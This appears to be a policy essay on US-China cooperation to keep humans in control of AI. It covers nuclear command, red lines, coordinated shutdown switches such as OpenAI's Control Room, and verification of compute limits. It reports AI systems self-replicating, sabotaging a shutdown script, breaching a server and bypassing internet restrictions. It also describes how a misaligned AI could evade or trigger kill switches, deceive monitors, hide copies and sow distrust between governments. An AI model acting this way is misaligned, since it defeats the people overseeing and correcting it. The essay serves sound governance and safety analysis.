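Britain, France and the United States made a broader nuclear commitment in 2022 than Biden and Xi later did. In a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that reach a leader before a decision. The three governments did not specify which actions are critical, and they have no means of checking whether the others comply.

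Russia does not appear to have made a comparable pledge. Under its published doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This implies a human decision, but the doctrine does not mention AI. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to let a few duty officers order a retaliatory launch if an attack killed the leadership. Sullivan has written that Moscow has elsewhere opposed wording like that of the Lima statement.

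Vladimir Putin had an opportunity to make the missing pledge in Shenzhen, where he joined Trump and Xi for a three-way summit on the same day. All three governments published nearly the same declaration, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Greek news site Newsbomb, which printed the full text, noted that it did not mention AI. The dialogue would be a natural place to ask Russia for the pledge, but the declaration sets no timetable for the talks.

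### What a limit takes away from an AI

An AI with authority over weapons could use or threaten force without anyone's help. If a person must give the order, the AI has to deceive or persuade that person, who may refuse or become suspicious. An AI that depends on power stations and chip factories would have little to gain from a general nuclear war, so limits on AI in nuclear decisions may matter most against malfunctions and threats, while limits on AI in conventional forces could matter more against a takeover. Carl Shulman's worry that robot armies might overthrow their own government applies only if the robots can fight without human orders.

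A shared limit could also help a government recognise a fault. Suppose American drone boats fire on a Chinese coastguard ship near Taiwan at three in the morning, while no other American forces are moving. Beijing could suspect that someone ordered the attack, that the United States had authorised the boats to choose their own targets, or that the boats had malfunctioned or come under an AI's control. For Beijing, the second explanation would be about as bad as the first, since the attack would still follow from American policy. If Beijing believed that Washington had ruled out such autonomy, it could discard the second explanation. The odd hour and the lack of other military activity would then point towards a fault. Washington could also admit the failure more easily, because the boats would have broken an American rule.

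But a promise that humans will control every attack could also backfire. If Washington has always insisted that a human orders every American attack, Beijing may well conclude that a human ordered one that an AI launched on its own. The two governments could reduce this danger by promising not to authorise machines to attack on their own, while openly admitting that machines can fail. The promise would also work better if the government whose system attacked quickly notified the other over the incident line. Otherwise, the victim would have to guess whether a human ordered the attack or a machine failed.

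### From sensor to order

The American launch procedure is the best documented, and it shows how much the Lima sentence leaves open. It starts with infrared satellites, which detect a rocket's heat soon after launch. Software then distinguishes the rocket from fires, sunlight and other sources of heat. An AI at this stage could produce a track for a missile that does not exist, through error or because someone or something had tampered with it.

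A few minutes after satellites report a missile, ground radars look for it, and officers assess whether the warning is genuine. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to make this judgment when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and ground radars showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Today an AI might combine the satellite and radar data into a single figure, such as 97 percent confidence in an attack. An officer who saw only that figure would have much less information with which to question the warning.

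If the officers believe the warning, the president joins a conference with military commanders. A missile from the other side of the world takes about half an hour to arrive, so after the earlier steps the president may have ten minutes or less to decide. The commanders present prepared options, for which AI could have chosen the targets, estimated the deaths and predicted the enemy's response. AI could also influence the decision by leaving out the option to wait. Experiments on how language models advise leaders in simulated crises give some reason to worry about this.

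The president then decides, and this is the only step that the Lima sentence clearly covers. After the president proves his identity with a code, officers turn the decision into a short encrypted order. Launch crews check the order against codes in their safes before two officers turn their keys. A forged order would violate the statement because it would take the decision away from the president, though the codes make forgery hard. An AI that controlled the communications could still delay a genuine order or stop a message calling off the attack.

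A small calculation shows why the steps before the decision matter so much. The chance of a launch by mistake is

$$P(\text{mistaken launch}) = P(\text{false alarm}) \times P(\text{launch} \mid \text{false alarm})$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a convincing false alarm reaches the president in 2 percent of years. If officers can compare it with evidence that no AI has processed, the president might order a launch in 5 percent of those cases. The yearly risk would then be $0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$, or one in 1,000. If every screen in the room showed the same AI's conclusion, the 5 percent might rise to 50 percent and the yearly risk to one in 100. Both cases would satisfy the Lima statement, because a human would make the decision in each. A hostile AI could also raise the 2 percent figure by causing false alarms on purpose.

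The American military already tries to confirm an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar. A hostile AI would have to falsify data from both, which is difficult if separate software handles each and easier if one program merges them. Keeping the two sets of data separate until a person has seen both would therefore add more safety than another general promise of human control. This would take some time, which may become scarcer in China as well. The Pentagon expected much of China's growing arsenal to be at higher readiness by 2030, according to Asia Financial.

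### Red lines for the behaviour of AI

Researchers have also proposed limits on what AI systems themselves may do, whether military or civilian. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published a list in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. They said no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. They also wanted to rule out AI that seeks undue power, substantially helps people build weapons of mass destruction, or consistently misleads its designers and regulators about these dangers.

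The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations, and more than 200 prominent people supported it. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. Their examples of what to prohibit included giving AI control over nuclear launches, letting systems replicate themselves without permission, and building systems that people cannot immediately switch off. Governments have not reached such an agreement, with less than four weeks left before the deadline.

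A rival state could detect some breaches much more easily than others:

| Red line | What outsiders could observe | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons | Almost nothing before a launch | Software inside military command systems |
| Self-replication | Copies on rented or hijacked servers, and tests of public models | Copies in the developer's own data centres |
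| Resisting shutdown | Tests of public models, and agents still active after their owner has tried to stop them | Attempts inside a laboratory |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | Damage to the victims | Whether a person gave the order |
| Deceiving developers or regulators | Clumsy attempts | Successful ones |

Independent researchers have already tested models for two of these behaviours. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials, respectively. In 2025, the American group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. Neither group needed a government's permission or access to a laboratory. But the same methods don't work on unreleased models, which carried out most of the Hugging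 Face break-in.

The Fudan result also shows that the wording of a red line matters. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves, so arguably the models had human approval. But the scientists in Beijing wanted to rule out the ability to replicate unaided, and models that anyone could download seemed to have it within nine months. A ban on the ability would therefore cover software that is already on thousands of computers. It is more practical to ban the act, such as an AI copying itself to servers its developer had not authorised, and such copying leaves traces that a server company might notice. However, this ban would take effect only after an AI had started to spread.

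Such a limit could be useful even if the two governments never punished anyone for breaking it. They have not settled which incidents to report over the incident line, and an AI that copied itself without permission or kept running after an order to stop would be a clear case. The decision to report would then depend less on how much damage the AI had done, which is often small in the first hours. A capable AI would try to break the limit unnoticed, and if it succeeded, neither government would have anything to report.

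### What unverified promises have achieved

Sceptics can point to June 1998, when Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin promised not to aim their nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither could check what the other had done, and missile crews can restore a target within minutes. The promise changed so little that few people remember it. Robert Daly of the Wilson Center told CNA, in *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, that the Lima statement was the first nuclear agreement of its kind between the two countries, which is true only if one leaves out the 1998 promise.

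The sentence about nuclear war in the Shenzhen declaration has a more mixed history. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles and let inspectors check compliance. The sentence publicly committed both leaders to an aim that their later talks could build on, though it did not produce the treaty by itself. In January 2022 Russia repeated the sentence with the four other nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. It invaded Ukraine the next month, and Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert within days. After the Shenzhen summit, Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the new declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

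The Lima statement has not led to inspections or, as far as is known, to talks on nuclear command systems. The incident line came from a different president, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real organisations, so the statement probably did little to bring it about. Still, the statement's principle outlasted the administration that negotiated it. Trump, who had given Sullivan no assurances, has apparently endorsed a version that covers more than nuclear weapons. Congress also put a similar principle into a defence law in December 2024, which states as policy that carrying out a president's nuclear decision should require positive human action. Officials who want to keep AI out of the launch procedure can now cite both the endorsement and the law when a commander asks for more automation.

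A more detailed agreement would be harder to ignore. Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers could work through some together, such as one involving the drone boats near Taiwan, and list the decisions that each side would leave to people. They would at least learn whether "major" means the same thing in English and Chinese, and they would not have to reveal how their systems work.

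Even without verification, both governments will probably keep the nuclear promise, because few leaders want to give another person or a machine the power to start a nuclear war. In conventional war, however, a commander who thinks the enemy's drones choose their targets in seconds has a strong reason to stop waiting for human approval. Trump and Xi are not known to have agreed to anything that would let the commander check whether the drones do this.

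## Shutting down AI systems in rival countries together

If the United States and China are both running dangerous AI systems that have crossed a red line, neither can stop them all alone. They would need a coordinated shutdown, an arrangement in which rival states halt specified AI systems at the same time or in agreed steps. This would prevent a misaligned AI from gaining time while each government waits for the other to go first. The two countries are not known to have agreed to any such arrangement.

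"Shutdown" can mean pausing the training of new models, stopping a model in data centres at known locations, or removing copies running elsewhere, and some of these are much harder than others.

### Pausing training

Training is the easiest to stop, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can resume from the latest one. A company can pause training on its own authority. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused great cost and delays, but gave no figures. It had also promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached its Critical risk level until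 it had suitable safeguards, which Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary commitment.

Beijing can move quickly against a company. In November 2020, its regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's enormous share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The American government has less practice. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August.

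A two-week pause leaves some chips idle and causes a delay, but a pause of years would do much more damage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a pause of years, concedes that the United States would give up its lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Pausing training also doesn't stop finished models from running. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a test, so they could have continued during a pause that covered only training.

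### Stopping a model in known data centres

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models in its research data centres. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Every research job receives its own number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends its number to Control Room, which then rejects all further requests from that job. The rest of the job's software may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model.

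OpenAI's Control Room takes at most 35 seconds to halt a model, because it briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the number of requests. If Control Room breaks down or an intruder disables it, the models stop until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI would soon extend it to other research. The company also keeps checking for models that run outside the system.

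An incident in September showed that speed alone isn't enough. A research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

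Under the rules OpenAI published in August, its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the job. The decision could take an hour, about a hundred times as long as the halt itself takes. The monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

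Control Room covers only OpenAI's research, and the company has separate means of taking down its public models. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a halt. For a national halt, a government would need similar systems at every leading developer, and help from cloud companies whose customers run models on rented servers. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise doubted that the American government could shut down even specific machines.

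Halting public models would also be much more disruptive than halting research, since hospitals, banks and software companies would lose tools they use every day. Some of those tools defend against attacks. Hugging Face used AI models to investigate its intruders within hours, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. A total halt could therefore help an escaped AI by switching off the models that defenders would use against it. A better shutdown order would name the systems to stop and leave older, weaker models running for defence.

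A government that did not trust companies to obey a shutdown order could require an off-switch in their AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips with thousands of independent security blocks, each of which checks for a valid digital licence. An attacker could not revive a chip by disabling a few blocks, and fresh random numbers would prevent the reuse of old licences. But chips already in data centres do not have these blocks, and replacing them all would take years.

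### Removing copies elsewhere

OpenAI cannot use Control Room to stop a stolen copy of a model running on a hijacked server in Brazil. For such cases, Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, and neutralisation, which prevents it from coming back. An owner can isolate a single data centre within minutes. If that fails, governments would have to close groups of data centres or cut parts of the network, and other countries would have to do the same on their own territory.

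The last resort is to shut down electric power and industrial production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve this for an AI about to take power from humanity. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger any emergency response. If American and Chinese officials had never discussed thresholds, they would have to choose one during the emergency.

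Neutralising a misaligned AI could take months, and people might never be sure it had worked. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program, which reassembles the AI when it reads in the news that governments are relaxing their measures. The two governments would therefore have to agree on when to restart as well as when to stop. If China reconnected its networks while American engineers were still searching theirs, a surviving copy could spread through China and the search would have to begin again. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until engineers have checked them.

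### Who halts first

Suppose an AI has escaped and both governments are considering whether to halt their most advanced systems. The payoffs in the table are invented, with the American one listed first.

| | China halts | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States halts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States continues | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both governments do best if both halt, because only this deals with the danger. A government that continues alone gains a lead but still has an escaped AI to fear, so it gets 3 rather than 4. If Washington thinks that China will halt with probability $p$, halting is at least as good for the United States as continuing when

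$$4p + 0(1-p) \ge 3p + 1(1-p)$$

which simplifies to $p \ge 1/2$. China's calculation is the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player wants to cooperate if sufficiently assured that the other will.

A misaligned AI gains just by weakening that assurance. Suppose each government puts the chance of the other halting at 60 percent. Halting is then worth 2.4 to each and continuing 2.2, so both halt. If a forged message or a leaked quarrel lowers the estimate to 45 percent, halting is worth 1.8 and continuing 1.9, so both continue and each ends up with 1 instead of 4. The AI can cause this without convincing either government that the other is planning an attack. It might need to fool only one of them, because if Beijing learned that Washington's confidence had dropped, it would expect Washington to continue and have reason to continue too.

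How sure a government must be that its rival will halt also depends on how badly it would fare if it halted alone. A government that expected its rival to use the lead for military domination might value that outcome at −4 instead of 0. Halting would then be worth $4p - 4(1-p)$, and $p$ would have to be at least 5/6, or about 83 percent. A much smaller deception would be enough to upset such an agreement.

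Assurance would not be enough if continuing alone were worth more than the 4 from halting together. A government would then gain by continuing even if it were certain that its rival would halt. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it may well describe leaders who think that superintelligence is within reach and that their own laboratory would control it. Such leaders would halt only if they changed their minds about that or expected a penalty for continuing.

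The companies' behaviour in 2026 fits neither version perfectly. OpenAI paused some of its training while its competitors kept working, which suggests that a company can bear to pause alone if the pause is short and partial. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or work without stopping. All the frontier companies had also signed a joint letter on "pacing" development, so they apparently saw some value in moving together.

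### Ways to halt together

The simplest design is for both countries to halt their systems at the same moment. Washington and Beijing could agree over the incident line that named systems will stop at noon UTC and stay off for 24 hours, after which both governments would decide whether to extend the halt. Limiting the halt to a day limits what either could lose if the other cheated, but someone would still have to verify that each side's systems were off.

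The governments could instead halt in small steps, each waiting for the other to match it. Suppose that halting alone is worth −4, so that each government needs to be 83 percent sure of the other. Washington thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Beijing is reliable and will take every step, and a 40 percent chance that it is wavering and will take each step only half the time. The chance that Beijing takes the first step is then

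$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

or 80 percent, slightly too low. But if that step covers only a tenth of the systems, Washington can afford to take it anyway. Once Beijing has visibly matched it, the chance that Beijing is reliable rises to 75 percent, and the chance that it will take the next step rises to 87.5 percent. That is enough to continue.

Shutting systems down in steps has two weaknesses. A government that planned to cheat at the end would still take all the early steps. If each step took a day, the last of ten groups of systems would stop only on the tenth day, far too slow to contain an AI that is copying itself. Steps are better suited to a planned slowdown of training.

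The governments would handle an emergency better if they had already negotiated standing orders in calm conditions and could carry them out without further talks. An order could state that if an AI copies itself to servers its developer has not authorised, both countries halt all models of that family for 24 hours. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be a useful addition because it would require officials who could not agree on what had happened to pause instead of continuing to argue.

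A standing order to halt can go wrong if people see the halt coming. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that suspended trading when share prices fell by 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator then dropped it. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. A laboratory that saw a halt coming might likewise rush to finish a training run or copy its weights to a hidden site. The trigger should therefore be an event that outsiders cannot see approaching, unlike a falling share price.

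### Plan A and the rival's switch

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a much more ambitious design called *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the deal has to work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. The two countries put new chips under joint control and move nearly all existing ones to data centres that both can audit.

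Companies keep building data centres during the pause, and by 2033 the world has about a hundred times as much computing power. The group estimates that each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the race that followed would be about 25 times faster than the one it had prevented.

The plan, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, would therefore give each country the means to destroy the other's new computing power. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres, without attacking American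 soil. The threat is meant to lower the payoff from continuing alone.

A switch held by the rival would also help against a misaligned AI. An AI that had deceived its American developer, or corrupted the software meant to stop it, would still depend on messages from officials in Beijing. It would have to defeat a second set of people and machines, in a country it might not have access to.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether the rival would use the switch. If the United States broke the deal, China could cut off the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the United States from soon rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. The American laboratory could meanwhile have copied its weights elsewhere. Chinese leaders might well prefer to join the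 race. Even a few days of hesitation could be too long, because a secret burst of progress might be over by then.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but both governments would have to give AI authority over major military action, which Bessent said Trump and Xi had just agreed to withhold. A misaligned AI that gained control of the bombers could start a war by reporting a violation that never happened.

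Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree, and they are unlikely to welcome data centres that a neighbour has permission to bomb. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that host countries have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the plan's supporters give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. On a Lawfare podcast in August, Daniel Kokotajlo regretted that the scenario has almost no serious American regulation before the deal with China. He now thinks that acting at home first would make a deal more likely. Control Room fits this view, since a government that has never halted its own laboratories cannot credibly promise to do so at noon tomorrow.

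### False alarms and abuse

A shared shutdown switch needs a rule about who may use it. Suppose each country's monitors raise a false alarm on 1 percent of days and detect 80 percent of real escapes, and that errors are independent between countries.

| Who can order a halt | False halts | Real escapes caught | Caught if the AI has blinded one country's monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either government | About 7 days a year | 96% | 80% |
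| Only both together | About 1 day in 27 years | 64% | 0% |

If both governments have to agree to a shutdown, there are almost no false halts, but a misaligned AI can prevent a shutdown by deceiving only one of them. If either can act alone, the AI has to deceive both, but the two countries lose a week of work every year to false halts. They could combine the rules. Either government could halt research on frontier models for a few hours, which would disrupt little work, and both would have to agree to anything longer or broader.

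A switch that paused a few research projects for less than a day would also be less tempting to abuse, since neither side would gain much from using it in, for example, a Taiwan crisis. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that a government could use the power to destroy computing for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' computing. Leaders in either country would also worry that an unstable successor on the other side might use that power.

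The same critique argues that the plan lacks a clear signal for using the switch. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but evidence that an AI is becoming dangerous would come from experts who often disagree. The plan also does not say how the two governments would settle a dispute before one of them resorted to destruction. One of the plan's authors replied by inviting better proposals and saying that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present. That may be true of the plan's transparency rules, but a switch that could wreck an economy needs a dispute procedure before anyone installs it, although a simpler procedure could be enough for a halt of a few hours.

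### An AI that attacks the switch

An AI could try to keep the halt order from taking effect. A model more capable than the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July might find a way to run outside Control Room, or alter the list of jobs allowed to continue. Another AI model does some of the monitoring, and a scheming model might deceive it or persuade it to cooperate. Gruetzemacher recommends emergency power switches that people operate by hand. Guards could use these without relying on any software, but they would still have to believe the order.

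An AI could also do the opposite and trigger the switch. If chips stop whenever "continue" messages fail to arrive, an AI could disable a country's data centres by jamming the messages. This would be foolish for an AI running in those data centres, but useful to one that has already moved elsewhere. Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. The remaining 1.5 percent might be too few for a rival state to build a superintelligence quickly, but could be plenty for an escaped model to run on while everyone else's chips were off.

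An AI could also cause repeated false alarms until officials stopped responding. To prevent this, the two governments could record the cause of every halt and repair any faulty monitor, while leaving the rule in place. They could also hold regular drills, which would test the switch and make an hour without frontier models routine. Drills would be a poor defence against an AI that behaves well until it is ready to act, because such an AI would let them succeed.

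### Sabotage without an agreement

A government that gave up on reaching an agreement could try to stop its rival's AI by force. Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out this idea in 2025 as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The Center for AI Safety summarises it as deterrence in which any state that aggressively pursues AI dominance faces preventive sabotage. The sabotage could range from a cyberattack that covertly ruins a training run to a missile strike on a data centre.

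MAIM does not depend on trust, and it could stop a system whose owner refused to halt. It could also help in the version of the game where continuing alone has a payoff of 5. If a government expected sabotage to reduce that payoff to 3, it would again prefer to halt whenever it thought its rival was at least 50 percent likely to do so. The threat of sabotage could therefore push both sides towards an agreement, provided neither mistook it for preparation for war.

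It also requires a state to know when its rival's project has become dangerous. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard this is. A spy might see a large data centre without knowing whether the models inside it were designing medicines or better AI. A government could therefore attack a harmless project on suspicion, or wait for proof and act too late.

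Another drawback of using sabotage against a misaligned AI is that the victim may not know what has happened. If American malware caused a Chinese training run to fail, engineers might blame their own model, a criminal or the United States. An AI could also damage the data centre and leave traces that pointed to the United States, or provoke American sabotage by feeding US intelligence false reports of a Chinese breakthrough. Even a successful attack on a data centre would not remove copies of the AI that had already left it, and China would be much less willing to help look for them afterwards.

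After one or two acts of sabotage, each state would also have good reason to move its most important computers underground, spread them over many sites and keep their locations secret. If the two governments later decided to halt their systems together, they would first have to tell each other where those systems were.

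## Checking what a rival says about its AI systems

A government that halts its AI systems gains little if its rival doesn't believe it has done so. Verification is checking, by technical or human means, whether a state's statements about its AI systems are true. It would remove much of the doubt that a misaligned AI can exploit, since neither government would have to take the other at its word. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials would discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Neither government appears to have offered to let the other inspect its AI systems.

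### Four claims

The two governments would mostly need to check four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could escape notice | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have halted these systems" | Satellite images, power readings, cameras, inspectors | Chips at undeclared sites | The equipment exists, but no agreement to install it |
| "This training run stayed within the limit" | Chip records, power readings, recomputed samples | Hidden chips, more efficient methods | Designs and laboratory tests |
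| "The incident was an accident" | Sealed logs, reruns of the agent, interviews, whistleblowers | An order that nobody wrote down | Possible in single cases if a company opens its records |
| "The model is contained" | Network monitoring, lists of copies | A copy that left before monitoring began | No reliable method |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), says inspectors have to check both that a state's declared AI work is what the state says it is and that the state isn't running anything it hasn't declared. The paper proposes six layers of evidence. The three technical layers are security features on chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Ideally each layer would be enough by itself to expose a violation, so a cheating state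 would have to defeat all six. The human layers need little new technology, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to reveal it or lies badly. A determined state could probably get round the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study from the same month, compared types of agreement. It found that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. It rated a joint system to detect emergencies as only a "maybe" after the same period. Verification of AI weapons would still be limited by then, which is discouraging for the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions.

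### Checking a halt

A complete halt is the easiest claim to check, because a chip without power cannot compute. One H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the substations and waste heat of a site that size. They reveal little that a rival's spies don't already know, and they can be used without the other state's permission. But they can't show which chips in a warm building are running.

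A meter on the incoming power cable gives a much better reading, provided inspectors have checked for other cables and generators. Inspectors could also watch the gates, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates as highly feasible within two years, since a data centre's existing fences and cameras would probably suffice if both sides could use them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. It allowed inspectors to spend 13 years outside former missile factories, weighing and sometimes x-raying vehicles big enough to carry a missile. Cameras inside the building would reveal more, including how a company arranges its machines, so they should point only at the places where someone might add or remove chips.

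These methods work less well for a partial halt. If the two governments stopped their newest models but kept older ones running for defence, the buildings would still give off heat and use electricity, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing.

### The draft agreement and its limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

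| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No approval needed |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$ | Banned |

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. States would update their lists of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors could install meters and cameras, rerun declared work, and restrict the connections between chips, because training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

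A simple calculation shows why counting chips is useful. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, and assume that training uses 40 percent of this capacity for 30 days:

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (30 \times 86{,}400) \approx 1.04 \times 10^{25}$$

That is about ten times the banned amount, which the site would pass after roughly three days. MIRI's table gives 1.2 days because it assumes faster, less precise arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can therefore work out the most training it could have done, even if the owner hides everything else. By MIRI's figures, a group of 16 chips would need two years to reach $10^{24}$ operations, so the treaty can exempt such groups.

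The limit applies to the amount of computing, but the resulting model's capability is what matters. MIRI cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took $10^{24}$ operations to train would take about $10^{23}$ after two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which would be harder to police than a data center.

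### A trained model on one server

Limits on training also do little about a model that already exists. To produce one token, a fragment of a word, a model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses. If it uses 100 billion parameters, that makes $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token. A server with eight of the same chips, running for 30 days at 40 percent use, would perform

$$8 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (30 \times 86{,}400) \approx 8.3 \times 10^{21}$$

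operations. This is below the lowest threshold in the draft, and the server is too small for its owner to have to declare it. Generating text often uses chips much less efficiently than training, but even at 4 percent use the server could write about 4 billion tokens in the month, as much text as tens of thousands of novels.

An escaped model could therefore plan, write software and send messages without breaking any limit on training. The limits would make it harder for anyone, including the escaped model, to build a more dangerous successor, but they wouldn't help to find that model. MIRI acknowledges that checking what existing models do is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one, and gives this as a reason to stop training early. The agents that broke into Hugging Face suggest that existing models can already do some kinds of harm.

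### Finding the chips

All of this assumes inspectors know where the chips are. MIRI expects intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 H100s fairly easily. It is unsure about sites with 1,000, and thinks those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Sales records would help, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. But the draft also estimates that smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would supply ten secret sites like the one in the calculation.

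A correct record of a chip's location may not reveal who is using the chip. On November 16, 2026, Washington ordered overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the new rules also require extra licences for chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia. Chinese companies had been renting computing power there that they could not legally buy. The records could one day support a treaty, but Washington is collecting them to hold China back. Beijing would be unlikely to volunteer similar records unless it knew they would not lead to tighter export controls.

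### Finding out what the chips are doing

A power meter can detect AI training because the power use rises and falls about once a second, as thousands of chips switch between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that measured a whole data centre's power use at least twice a second. If the operator did not try to hide the training, their method recognised at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1 percent of the time.

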